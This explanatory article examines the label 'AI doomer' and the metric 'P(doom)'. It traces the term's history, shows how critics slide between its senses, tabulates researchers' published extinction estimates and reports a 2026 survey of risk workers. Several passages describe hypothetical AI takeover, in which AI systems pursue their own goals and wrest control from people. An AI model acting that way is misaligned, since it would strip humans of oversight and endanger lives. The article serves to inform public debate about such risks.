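# The depiction of everyone concerned about AI risk as certain of doom

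## What "AI doomer" and "P(doom)" mean

An AI doomer, in the loosest sense, is someone who thinks that artificial intelligence may cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Critics of such warnings use the word more than the people who give them, and many critics use it to mean someone who is sure that AI will kill everyone. "P(doom)" is a person's stated probability that AI will lead to an existential catastrophe. Critics call people who put that probability at 10 percent doomers as readily as those who put it at 99 percent, even though an estimate of 10 percent is not a claim to be sure.

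### The worry and the people who have it

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Most versions of the worry are about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Landau-Taylor (2025), a critic who doubts several of the argument's premises, gives a usable summary of it in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*. More intelligent beings can outcompete less intelligent ones, as humans outcompeted the mastodon and the Neanderthal. A superintelligence would pursue whatever goals its makers had given it, including any they gave it by mistake. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. If alignment fails, the system may eliminate humanity while rearranging the world for some other purpose.

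AI could also cause a catastrophe while under human control. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes both loss of control and the possibility that people will use very capable AI as a weapon, for instance to develop a biological agent or attack critical infrastructure.

Extinction is one of several bad outcomes, and the differences matter when people assign probabilities to them. In an AI takeover, AI systems seize control from humans against their will, which may or may not end with everyone dead. Disempowerment is a lasting loss of human control over the future, which people may survive. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, distinguished loss of control from death in a remark that month, which appears in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). He expects that if people build superintelligence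 without more robust alignment, they "will permanently lose control of it", but says only that "most people could die" if that happens.

The people who share some version of this worry have little else in common. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are academics who helped found modern neural-network research. Evan Hubinger leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, one of the companies building the most capable AI systems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded, has argued about the problem for two decades. Groups such as Pause AI campaign for a halt to AI development. A neutral name for all of them is "the concerned", meaning people who think AI has a real chance of causing an existential catastrophe and that this calls for action now, whatever probability they give.

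The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, published their best-known joint statement, the *Statement on AI Risk*, on 30 May 2023. In a single sentence, the signatories say that mitigating the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", along with pandemics, nuclear war and other threats to whole societies. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and researchers who wrote the standard textbooks on artificial intelligence, deep learning and reinforcement learning. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology, and notes that no leader of Meta had signed.

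The sentence neither states nor implies a probability. Plenty of people want governments to guard against nuclear war without thinking it likely, and someone who gave extinction from AI a 2 percent chance could sign as comfortably as someone who gave it 90 percent. The centre explained in the preamble that it wanted to make severe risks easier to talk about and to let experts see how many of their colleagues took them seriously. Fewer people would have signed if the sentence had included a number. A signature therefore shows that the person thinks the risk deserves priority. It also suggests that they don't believe extinction is unavoidable, since someone who did would have no reason to ask anybody to mitigate the risk.

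### From peak oil to AI

The word "doomer" predates the debate about AI. In the 2000s, people used it on internet forums about peak oil, the theory that oil production would soon fail and cause industrial society to collapse. A Canadian newspaper reported the usage in 2008. Even then, the word did not reliably mean someone who had given up, because some doomers were resigned to collapse while others were preparing for it. Paul Chefurka, who accepted the label, advised readers of his website to eat lower on the food chain, modify their houses and think about not having children. Chris Lisle, a US Army Ranger who wrote survival advice for the same audience, told his fellow doomers to "adopt a positive attitude".

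It came closer to that meaning in 2018, when users of the message board 4chan began drawing mocking caricatures with names modelled on "boomer". Their Doomer was a man in his twenties, smoking and dressed in dark clothes, who had "simply stopped trying". People in the climate debate then used the word for those who thought catastrophe was unavoidable. In 2019 the novelist Jonathan Franzen argued in *The New Yorker* that people should stop pretending they could avert climate catastrophe, and commentary on his essay introduced "doomer" to a general audience. Jem Bendell, a professor of sustainability, argued similarly in his self-published paper *Deep Adaptation* that civilisation would soon break down, that there was no chance of stopping this, and that people should prepare to live with it. Readers had downloaded the paper more than half a million times by March 2020. The climate scientist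 Michael Mann attacked it as a new form of denial because he thought it led to the same inaction.

Mann complained that climate doomers discourage action, but most people who use "AI doomer" as an insult mean someone who demands too much action, such as regulation, a pause or a treaty. The word is now aimed at people who say it is not too late, yet it still carries its old associations with resignation and inaction.

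The word stuck to AI partly because people concerned about AI risk have no agreed name for themselves. By Landau-Taylor's account, most of them first called their cause "AI safety", until people with smaller worries, such as biased or offensive chatbots, took over the phrase. They switched to "AI alignment", and the same thing happened. Yudkowsky then proposed "AI notkilleveryoneism" as a name that others couldn't take over, but hardly anybody adopted it. Meanwhile, opponents called them "AI doomers", and some accepted the name because they had nothing better. At least one reader who knows the movement disputes that it deliberately changed its name from safety to alignment, but outsiders still had no other name they understood.

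The "P" in "P(doom)" stands for probability. The earliest known use of the term is in a comment that the programmer Tim Tyler left in May 2009 on LessWrong, a web forum associated with Yudkowsky whose members like to put numbers on their beliefs. Tyler, who was not worried himself, asked why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom). One of his suggestions was that they wanted attention, and he observed that the astronomer Martin Rees drew attention when he wrote of a probability of 0.5 in his book *Our Final Century*. The discussion was about predictions of the end of the world in general, not about AI in particular.

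For years only LessWrong members and AI researchers used the expression. It reached the press in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and Hinton and Bengio began to warn the public. That November, in *Doomer vs Accelerationist*, Waite (2023) explained it to the readers of a fashion and culture magazine and described it as a kind of dark joke. It reached a mass audience only in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a post that accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. The post drew more than 110 million views. Hubinger backed him in public, writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and putting the odds of extinction within a decade at over 10 percent. Axios described an online panic among people who had not known that researchers made such estimates.

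People who state a P(doom) can mean different things by it. Some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. They also differ on the period the estimate covers. Many have in mind a conditional probability, which assumes that something else happens first, such as someone building superintelligence. The number may be an independent impression, based only on the person's own reasoning, or an all-things-considered estimate, which also gives weight to the views of others. Hinton has given both, and they differ widely. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, complains that people misunderstand each other when they leave all this unsaid. He also argues, according to AISafety.info's *What is "p(doom)"?*, that people now use a high figure to show which social group they belong to.

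### Three senses of "AI doomer"

The most useful sorting of the label is the one in AISafety.info's *What is an "AI doomer"?*, an entry on a website that answers common questions about AI risk. Any of three views, in slightly different words from the entry's, can get a person called a doomer:

1. Extinction from AI is plausible enough to pay attention to, and to make sacrifices to prevent.
2. Extinction from AI is highly probable, though still worth trying to prevent.
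3. Extinction from AI is inevitable, and there is no point in trying to prevent it.

The "plausible" view is the common one. AISafety.info attributes it to many AI researchers, engineers, policy analysts and heads of laboratories, and cites the 2023 statement as evidence. It includes people who would be surprised to be called doomers. Lina Khan, while she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was an optimist when an interviewer asked about her P(doom). When the interviewer asked whether that meant zero, she said no, it was more like 15 percent.

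Yudkowsky and others at MIRI think doom is highly probable, as do some people outside the institute, including the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the probability at 99.99 percent. They expect efforts to prevent it to fail but think it right to try anyway.

The "inevitable" view is familiar from the climate debate, where Bendell came close to it, but it is uncommon among people who write about AI. Even Yudkowsky, whom a newcomer might expect to hold it, has made proposals that suggest he believes the outcome depends on what governments do. In *Time* in 2023, he called on them to shut down the large computing centres that train the most powerful systems, agree on an international treaty, and enforce it with airstrikes on rogue data centres if necessary.

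Everyone who thinks extinction highly probable and worth fighting also thinks it plausible enough to act on, so Yudkowsky counts as a doomer in both senses. Khan's 15 percent commits her only to the weaker view. The "inevitable" view contradicts both of the others about what to do, since it implies doing nothing. The word "doomer" therefore covers people who want governments to act at once and people, if there are any, who think action is a waste of time. The "inevitable" view also combines two separate claims, that extinction is very likely and that trying to prevent it is pointless. A very high P(doom) does not by itself make someone a fatalist, just as a surgeon may think an operation has one chance in a hundred of success and still operate.

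How likely a catastrophe is and what to do about it are partly separate questions, yet "doomer" suggests an answer to both. Rob Bensinger, a writer at MIRI, has proposed separate terms for each. His terms refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities as broad as a human being's. He would call people who put the chance of catastrophe below about 2 percent "AGI risk fractionalists", those between 2 and 20 percent "AGI-wary", those from 20 to 80 percent "AGI-alarmed", and those above 80 percent "AGI-grim". He has further names for positions on when, if ever, anyone should build AGI. On this scale Khan is wary and Yudkowsky grim. The labels make the two groups hard to confuse, but they have not caught on.

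The word "doomer" also causes confusion because, outside the field, it generally means a pessimist about technology or about the future as a whole. Many people concerned about AI risk are neither. They expect technical progress to do a great deal of good, but make an exception for one kind of AI.

### How writers slide from one sense to another

An ambiguous word does no harm if a writer keeps to one meaning. It misleads readers when a writer defines doomers as people who hold a strong view and then includes people who hold only a weaker one.

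Waite does this in a small way. He describes doomers as people with a high P(doom). A few paragraphs later, he presents the opposite of technological optimism as the view that machines, once they are clever enough, "will be the cause" of death and ruin on a large scale, whether because their goals differ from humanity's or because bad actors get hold of them. He cites the opinion of hundreds of industry leaders for this, but the statement that industry leaders had signed six months earlier was about mitigating a risk, and the word "will" is Waite's. He does add that most people stand somewhere between the extremes, but by then he has already placed the industry leaders at one of them.

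A longer example is the philosopher Émile P. Torres's June 2024 polemic in Salon, *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*. Torres begins by ascribing to "many doomers" the strong view that if someone builds AGI soon, without knowing how to align it, the default outcome is the death of everyone on Earth. Torres later says that the founders of several AI companies have voiced "doomer concerns", and quotes them. One of them, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, says that the destruction of humanity is a possible outcome and that "at the very least as a tail risk we should take it seriously". A tail risk is an unlikely, extreme event, so Amodei was saying close to the opposite of "default outcome", yet Torres quotes him in support of that view.

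The other quotations vary in how well they support the "highly probable" view. Shane Legg of DeepMind called AGI his "number 1 risk for this century", and Elon Musk called it the biggest existential threat. Both statements rank AGI against other risks, and the largest of several risks may still be small. Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI will "most likely sort of lead to the end of the world" does fit the view if taken literally. Torres's main point, however, is that the people who warn about AGI helped to start and finance the companies now racing to build it. That charge would be just as serious against someone whose P(doom) was 5 percent. Treating concern about AI as a belief that doom is highly probable adds nothing to the argument, which may be why neither Torres nor an editor corrected it.

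Landau-Taylor's essay, published in *Palladium Magazine* in January 2025, also identifies a group by its fear and then attributes a forecast to it. It opens with a coalition that fears AI "could" doom humanity. It later says "the AI Doomers" believe that alignment is far more likely to fail than to succeed, and that a superintelligence with the wrong goals "will" eliminate humanity. He defines the group broadly, naming six organisations of lobbyists and activists, including Pause AI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and mentioning many similar ones. Elsewhere he includes major charitable funders and the president of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises the US government.

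The essay drew a long discussion on LessWrong, where many of the people it describes could reply. One reader objected to the idea of a single doomer movement, arguing that more and more people are noticing what AI can do and will naturally react in different and partly incompatible ways. Another said that Landau-Taylor had greatly overstated how many policy organisations want a pause. According to this reader, most of them pursue transparency about AI development, public money for safety research, groundwork for international agreements and similar measures that they think are useful whatever happens to the pace of development. Others said that he had misunderstood the purpose of delay, which for most people they knew was to gain time for technical work on alignment and had little to do with waiting for better governments.

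These replies carry weight because they are specific, though they come from interested parties. Landau-Taylor does acknowledge some variety among the concerned. He says that they disagree about whether to ally with other critics of AI, and that their leading thinkers hold their predictions about dates more loosely than their followers do. One reader who disagreed with much of the essay still called it the best sociological account of the movement they had seen. But the essay doesn't acknowledge any variety on the central question of how likely its doomers think doom is.

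Some writers go further and say that people worried about AI consider doom inevitable. In *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, Chilson (2026) reviews *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI. He says they believe that research will "inevitably" produce superintelligent machines, which will "inevitably" kill everyone. But the book's title makes the deaths conditional on someone building the machines, and Yudkowsky and Soares wrote it to prevent that. Chilson's first "inevitably" drops the condition. Big Technology's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* says that a cadre of critics rose to fame by "claiming AI would soon kill us", and that letters calling for a pause in research brought the idea into the mainstream. The best known of those letters, from 2023, asked for a six-month pause.

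### The quarrel over the word

Some people concerned about AI risk would like others to stop using the word "doomer". A LessWrong member argued in a post, which others have cited ever since, that the word describes what kind of person someone is, rather than a belief they hold on current evidence and could revise next week. In the member's view, it divides people into doomers and non-doomers, who then defend their tribe when they ought to be weighing evidence. The member also considered the word hostile, because outsiders use it far more often than the people it describes, it echoes "boomer", and people who used it on Twitter mostly meant it unkindly.

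The third complaint is ambiguity, for which the writer had some casual evidence. The writer had taken "doomer" to mean someone with a P(doom) above about 80 percent, but asked a few people at a party and found that they understood the word differently. The post recommends spelling out the meaning, even if that takes more words, as in "people who assign 80 percent or more to doom". If a short label is needed, it suggests "AI pessimist" for someone who thinks a bad outcome quite likely and "AI concerned" for someone who thinks it possible enough to worry about.

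Several commenters defended the word. The most forceful pointed out that people concerned about AI risk spend tens of millions of dollars a year on a political programme, that the public is bound to call them something, and that they have themselves abandoned every other name. This commenter preferred a rude name to an inaccurate one. Landau-Taylor excuses his own usage on much the same ground. A second commenter used "doomer" for a cluster of beliefs found around MIRI, of which pessimism was only one, so "AI pessimist" could not replace it. A third noted that "AI pessimist" would also cover scholars such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, who are equally severe critics of the AI industry and of the people who predict doom. People at Constellation, a shared office for AI safety researchers in Berkeley, and at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of their work, reportedly said "doomer" to each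 other without meaning to insult anyone.

Some people who are concerned about AI risk also call themselves doomers. Emmett Shear, the co-founder of the video site Twitch, wrote "I'm a doomer" on Twitter in August 2023, three months before he served for a few days as chief executive of OpenAI. In the same post he described himself as more or less an accelerationist, someone who believes in developing technology as fast as possible, about everything except the attempt to build human-level AI. His estimate of the probability of doom has ranged from 5 to 50 percent. For Shear, being a doomer evidently doesn't require certainty of doom or pessimism about technology in general. The programmer Fernando Borretti uses the word for himself in a similar way in *The Education of a Doomer* (2026), which explains how he went from optimism about AI to being "extremely concerned".

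Defenders of the word are right that a movement needs a name and that a rude name can be accurate, but they do not all mean the same thing by it. The commenter with the MIRI cluster in mind means people who think extinction highly probable, while the one who complains of a costly political programme includes everyone who supports that programme, whatever probability they assign to extinction. A newspaper reader who meets both uses cannot tell them apart and will reasonably assume the more dramatic meaning. The politics of 2026 have not helped. That September, *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reported on President Trump's "war on AI doomers". The other side had found its own insult in "AI risk deniers", which *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) borrows from the language climate campaigners use for people who reject climate science.

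The term "AI doomer" is an insult, but it also carries a factual claim that people concerned about AI risk, as a group, regard extinction from AI as highly probable, or even as inevitable and not worth resisting. No one disputes that some of them think it highly probable. Whether the rest do depends on the probabilities they have given.

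## The probabilities that named researchers have published

Published estimates from people concerned about AI risk range from about 1 percent to just under 100 percent. The table below lists sixteen of them in roughly ascending order. Where someone has given several figures, the table uses a recent one for a reasonably clear event. "Not given" means that neither the person's quoted words nor the lists that repeat the figure include the information. "Doom" in quotation marks means that the event has no fuller description.

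| Person | Figure | Date | Event | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will MacAskill, philosopher | 1–40% | not given | existential catastrophe from AI takeover | not given | not given |
| Toby Ord, philosopher | about 10% | 2020, again in 2023 | existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | next 100 years | not given |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | over 10% | Sept 2026 | AI kills all humans | next 10 years | unclear |
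| Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of Ethereum | 12% | Aug 2025 | "doom" | not given | not given |
| Geoffrey Hinton, computer scientist | 10–20% | Oct 2026 | human extinction | "coming decades" | not given |
| Paul Christiano, OpenAI board | 15% | Sept 2026 | catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | next 3 years | none |
| Yoshua Bengio, computer scientist | about 20% | 2023 | AI "turns out catastrophic" | not given | not given |
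| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | Sept 2025 | things go "really, really badly" | not given | not given |
| Geoffrey Irving, AI safety researcher | about 50% | Oct 2026 | everyone dies | not given | someone builds superintelligence |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, forecaster, formerly of OpenAI | 70–80% | Apr 2025 | "doom" | not given | not given |
| Dan Hendrycks, head of the Center for AI Safety | over 80% | 2023 | "doom" | not given | not given |
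| Andrew Critch, AI safety researcher | 85% | Nov 2024 | "doom" | not given | not given |
| David Duvenaud, computer scientist | 85% | Apr 2025 | "doom" | not given | not given |
| Max Tegmark, physicist | over 90% | Apr 2025 | "doom" | not given | not given |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI | over 95% | not given | "doom" | not given | someone builds smarter-than-human AI |
| Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientist | 99.9–99.999999% | not given | "doom" | next 100 years | not given |

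### Tracing the figures

Ord's one in ten is the oldest figure and one of the clearest. In *The Precipice*, his 2020 book about threats to humanity's survival, it is the chance that unaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe within a century. Buterin's 12 percent is less clearly defined, but he also put extinction by 2050 at 9 percent or more, so extinction by then makes up most of his estimate. MacAskill's estimate is unclear. He is listed at both 1 to 10 percent and 10 to 20 percent, although both figures come from the same podcast. In a summary of his own view, he called the existential risk from AI takeover "high, but not extremely high" and gave 1 to 40 percent as an example.

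Bengio said in 2023 that he "got around, like, 20 percent probability that it turns out catastrophic"; he is quoted in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Amodei told Axios there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly", which could mean extinction or something much milder.

Hubinger specified an event and a period for his estimate, but reports differ on whether it is conditional. Axios mentioned no condition. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, reported that Hubinger considers the current risks low and that the 10 percent is for future AI without proper safeguards. If Maxwell is right, Hubinger would presumably give a lower figure for a world that adopts the safeguards.

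In September 2026, Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that 10 percent seemed a not unreasonable estimate of the risk. He thought 1 percent would be silly, but added that nobody knows how to estimate the risk properly. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 relayed the interview in *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026). In October he told *The Guardian* that AI had a 10 to 20 percent chance of causing human extinction in the coming decades, according to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026). Both estimates are close to the all-things-considered figure he gave in 2024. His independent impression that year was above 50 percent, so someone compiling a list of estimates could accurately quote him as giving either figure.

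Irving was until recently chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, and previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) put the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 percent. He explained that he was not claiming precision. Several basic disagreements about AI remain open, and he doubts that anyone will settle them before it is too late to change course. Later that month he clarified that the figure assumes someone builds superintelligence.

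At the high end, there are clear quotations from both Kokotajlo and Hendrycks. Kokotajlo called doom 70 percent likely in 2023 and said that people who put it below about 20 percent were "being very unreasonable". Critch and Duvenaud gave their figures on *Doom Debates*, an interview programme about AI risk. People repeat Tegmark's figure without a definition or a time period.

Yudkowsky's "over 95%" has no date, and some people attribute higher figures to him. Hinton once said that Yudkowsky was 99.999 percent confident, but *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* denies this and says that so many nines "would constitute an insane degree of confidence". The condition in Yudkowsky's row comes from his institute, MIRI, whose *The Problem* (2024) describes its researchers' view as a prediction of what will happen if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. Yampolskiy does give figures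 that high. His range leaves humanity between one chance in a thousand and one in a hundred million, a gap that suggests he means the number more as emphasis than as measurement.

### How many are close to certain

Three of the sixteen, Tegmark, Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy, put the probability above 90 percent, and another four put it from 70 to 90 percent. Seven gave figures of roughly 10 to 25 percent, among them Hinton, Bengio, the head of Anthropic and a member of OpenAI's board, though Hubinger's "over 10 percent" has no upper limit and fits this group only loosely. The table therefore contains seven "doomers" if the word means people who think doom more likely than not, which is too many to call a fringe, but at most three if it means people who are sure.

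The table is not a random sample, so its proportions should not be taken as those of the whole group. It was bound to include the best-known people with very high estimates, because they are quoted most often. A longer table would add a few more of these, such as Connor Leahy, a co-founder of the research group EleutherAI, at 90 percent or above, and Robert Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety, at 90 to 99 percent. It would also add Lina Khan at 15 percent, Elon Musk at up to 20 percent, and Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, who in 2023 estimated a chance of about 20 percent that AI would kill her before 2100. Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, said 0 to 10 percent in 2025.

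People who think the risk negligible are often in the same lists, but they are not part of the group that the word "doomer" depicts. The best known of them are:

- Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who said in 2024 that the probability was below 0.01 percent, less than that of an asteroid wiping out humanity.
- Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, who puts it at zero.
- Grady Booch, a software engineer, who in 2023 compared it to the chance that all the oxygen in his room would drift into one corner and suffocate him.

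Anyone who averages a list that includes them gets a number that describes neither side.

### What the lists leave out

A list of P(doom) figures can only include people who have given one. Three of the sixteen rows (Critch, Duvenaud and Buterin) come from the programme *Doom Debates*, and people who find the subject silly are less likely to spend an hour on it. This probably makes the listed figures higher.

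Many people who take the risk seriously decline to give a number. *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026) explains why the mathematician Timothy Gowers joined the scientific advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. Jacob Tsimerman, who founded the institute after announcing that he would give up mathematical research, is very worried. Gowers is not sure how worried he ought to be, and until recently he was more anxious about climate change. He joined because so much is at stake that he wants as many people as possible to think about it. He estimates that cutting the risk of extinction by even 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives in expectation. This argument doesn't require an estimate of the total risk, so Gowers does not appear in tables of published probabilities. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI,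 and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the leading textbook on AI, have also warned of extinction in terms too general to list as a probability. Some lists include Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, at "above 0%", but Altman had said only that the risk was big enough to take seriously, and Hassabis only that it was worth researching carefully.

Caution may bias published figures in the other direction, making them too low. In an online discussion of the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, one commenter complained that people who work on the risk tend to publish the lowest number they consider reasonable, which readers then take for a best guess. The commenter's examples included the careers charity 80,000 Hours, which in 2017 put the chance of a severe, perhaps existential, catastrophe within a century at 1 to 10 percent. Jacob Coxon made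 a similar charge in his resignation post, writing that many executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully for the press and express fear in private. Neither critic offers data, but both know the field from inside, and readers can't safely assume that the low figures are the candid ones. Nobody has measured how far this caution offsets the first bias.

Old figures also stay in circulation. Shane Legg's range of 5 to 50 percent comes from a 2011 interview, in which he was asked about the year after something like human-level AI arrives, but a widely read list dates it to 2025. PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* still describes Lina Khan as head of the Federal Trade Commission and Christiano as head of AI safety at a government institute, though both have left those posts. Readers may learn very little from an estimate made before GPT-4 about what the same person thinks now.

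People who compile these estimates also sometimes misreport a researcher's view. At least one has listed Kokotajlo's estimate as about 20 percent, when his view is that any estimate below that level is very unreasonable.

The people who compile the lists usually acknowledge that the entries are not about the same thing, which is the lists' biggest weakness. PauseAI warns that missing time horizons make comparison difficult. It counts mass death from an engineered disease, social collapse after a cyberattack and a nuclear war started by AI as possible forms of doom, alongside an AI takeover. *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, a chart from Simon Fraser University, comes with a similar warning. It groups people by whether they think outside control of AI can work, and the number is secondary. In the table above, only five of the sixteen rows have a period and only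 two have a definite condition. Ranking Ord's 10 percent below Christiano's 15 percent is close to meaningless, because Ord was thinking of a permanent catastrophe at any time in a century and Christiano of a loss of control by September 2029.

Some critics reject the numbers altogether. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that giving a probability implies expertise, and that nobody can have expertise here because no one has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, similarly dismissed Hinton's figure as based on neither science nor research. Hinton replied that he wanted to convey that something extremely serious might really happen, not to make a prediction, and pointed out that nobody would get into a car with a 10 percent chance of rolling over. Irving and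 Christiano attach similar disclaimers to their own figures.

Gold makes a good case against treating 10 percent as a measurement of the danger. That argument matters much less for whether people concerned about AI risk are certain of doom. Someone who says 10 percent may be badly wrong about AI, but their estimate is still quite reliable evidence that they aren't certain.

### People who have changed their estimates

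Hendrycks has moved the furthest in public. In 2023 he put his P(doom) above 80 percent and said it had been about 20 percent two years earlier. That change took him from the range of Bengio's and Hinton's estimates to nearer Yudkowsky's. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, has also raised his estimate, to about 70 percent. Kokotajlo's has changed little. He said 70 percent in 2023 and 70 to 80 percent in 2025.

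Hinton put the probability at about 10 percent in 2023, when he began to speak out. He raised it a year later and has stayed between 10 and 20 percent since. His estimate of when the danger will arrive has changed much more. He told *Newsnight* that he used to think it was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps 10 or less. A 10 percent risk is far more urgent within a decade than within half a century, so the percentage alone understates how much his view has changed.

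Christiano has published enough figures to need a table of his own.

| Date | Estimate | Event | Period or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 22% | AI takeover | no fixed period |
| April 2023 | 20% | most humans die | within 10 years of building powerful AI |
| April 2023 | 46% | humanity has irreversibly messed up its future | within 10 years of building powerful AI |
| 9 September 2026 | 4% | catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | next year |
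| 9 September 2026 | 15% | the same | next 3 years |
| 9 November 2026 | "something like a coin flip" | AI takeover | next 3 years, if development goes as fast as possible |
| 16 November 2026 | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" | AI takeover | next year |

Christiano's 2023 figures depend heavily on the question asked, and *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* breaks them down further. Lists of researchers' estimates tend to give his 46 percent figure, rounded to 50, although it includes disasters that involve neither extinction nor takeover. Christiano warned at the time that he might say 33 percent one day and 66 the next, and that readers should treat his numbers as having half a significant figure.

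The press quoted a sentence from Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (September 2026) about losing control of superintelligence for good unless alignment improves. That sentence sounds close to certain, but a footnote gives his overall estimate as 4 percent over one year and 15 percent over three. The two are consistent because he is unsure how soon superintelligence will arrive, and he hopes that developers and governments will improve alignment or slow down first. Someone who read only the main text could easily have grouped him with Yudkowsky.

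Two months later Christiano was blunter when he opened the Hinton Lectures, an annual series that Hinton organises in Toronto. He told the audience that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", in a talk that Wells (2026) quotes at length in *Driverless*. Christiano meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would run things on Earth, and that a person who tried to stop them would be as helpless as one who tried to stop the US military. He thought it "reasonably likely many people would die" in a takeover. He put the odds at roughly a coin flip if development continued as fast as possible, but hoped they were lower because he hoped governments would intervene. Wells writes in his subtitle that AI will "probably" kill most of us, which is a stronger claim than any in the passages he quotes.

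The coin-flip estimate is less of a change than it seems, though the three-year deadline was new. In a 2023 discussion of his estimates, Christiano had already put the chance of takeover at about 50 percent if nobody tried to avoid it. That condition is similar to development at full speed, but not quite the same.

In an interview a week after the first lecture, published as *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano described the one-year risk of takeover as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher than 10 percent if developers went full speed ahead without precautions. He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slows down. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) treats the remark as an estimate of 10 percent, which would be more than double Christiano's September figure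 of 4 percent. He may have meant something looser, since 4 percent is already closer by ratio to 10 percent (2.5 times larger) than to 1 percent (four times smaller).

Still, he had probably become more worried. Constantin reports that he pointed to the hundreds of mathematical results that systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month, and to evidence from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, that progress at Anthropic had sped up. It is less clear whether his estimate of the eventual risk has risen since 2023, because the September statement has no figure beyond three years. He may simply expect the same danger to arrive much sooner.

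### The newest estimates

More people with inside knowledge gave alarming figures in the autumn of 2026 than in any earlier season in the table. Hubinger, Hinton, Christiano and Irving all spoke between September and November. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas, gave 5 to 50 percent in October, depending on what counts as doom. Hinton warned at the Hinton Lectures that superintelligence was closer than people had expected and that nobody knew how to control it, as Field (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'*.

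None of these figures is above 50 percent, unless Christiano's "something like a coin flip" counts. The dated estimates above 80 percent are all older, from Hendrycks in 2023 to Duvenaud and Tegmark in April 2025. The people who gave those estimates may hold the same views or gloomier ones today. But the recent alarm has come mainly from people who think catastrophe is a serious possibility, and there is no sign in their estimates of a general move towards certainty.

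The periods these estimates cover have shortened more clearly than the percentages have risen. Ord put the risk at one in ten over a century, and Hubinger puts it at one in ten over a decade. Christiano now talks about periods of one and three years. Comparing only the percentages therefore hides how much worse the newer figures are. A steady risk of 10 percent per decade would add up to about 65 percent over a century.

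It is harder to say whether high estimates are becoming more common among everyone concerned about AI risk. People who have grown more frightened have a reason to announce it, and journalists have a reason to call them, but there is little reason to report on someone whose estimate has stayed at 10 percent since 2023.

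## Surveys of people who work on AI risk

Surveys reach people who would never publicly give a probability of doom, and they show how many people hold each view. The most direct test of whether people concerned about AI risk are certain of doom is a February 2026 survey of people about to attend the Summit on Existential Security. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs this small meeting for leaders and influential thinkers in work on threats to humanity's survival. The organisers asked, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Fifty-nine people agreed to let them publish the answers.

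### The summit survey

The median answer was 25 percent and the mean was 34 percent. The middle half of the answers lay between 14 and 50 percent. Answers in the twenties were the most common, with a second cluster at 50 percent and above. Nine people, or 15 percent of the group, gave 70 percent or more. Answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent.

Nobody in the group was certain of doom, and the highest estimate was 95 percent. The median respondent saw a 25 percent chance that humanity would die out or lose control of its future this century, and about three-quarters of the group gave 50 percent or less. On Rob Bensinger's scale of labels, the median respondent would be "AGI-alarmed", which is far from "AGI-grim".

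It is still fair to call the respondents alarmed, since none of them put the risk below 5 percent. The median respondent gave a 50 percent chance that by 2033 AI could do more than 90 percent of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, so the moderate risk figures don't come from a belief that powerful AI is far away. Respondents who expected such AI sooner tended to give a higher risk, but the correlation was weak (−0.25).

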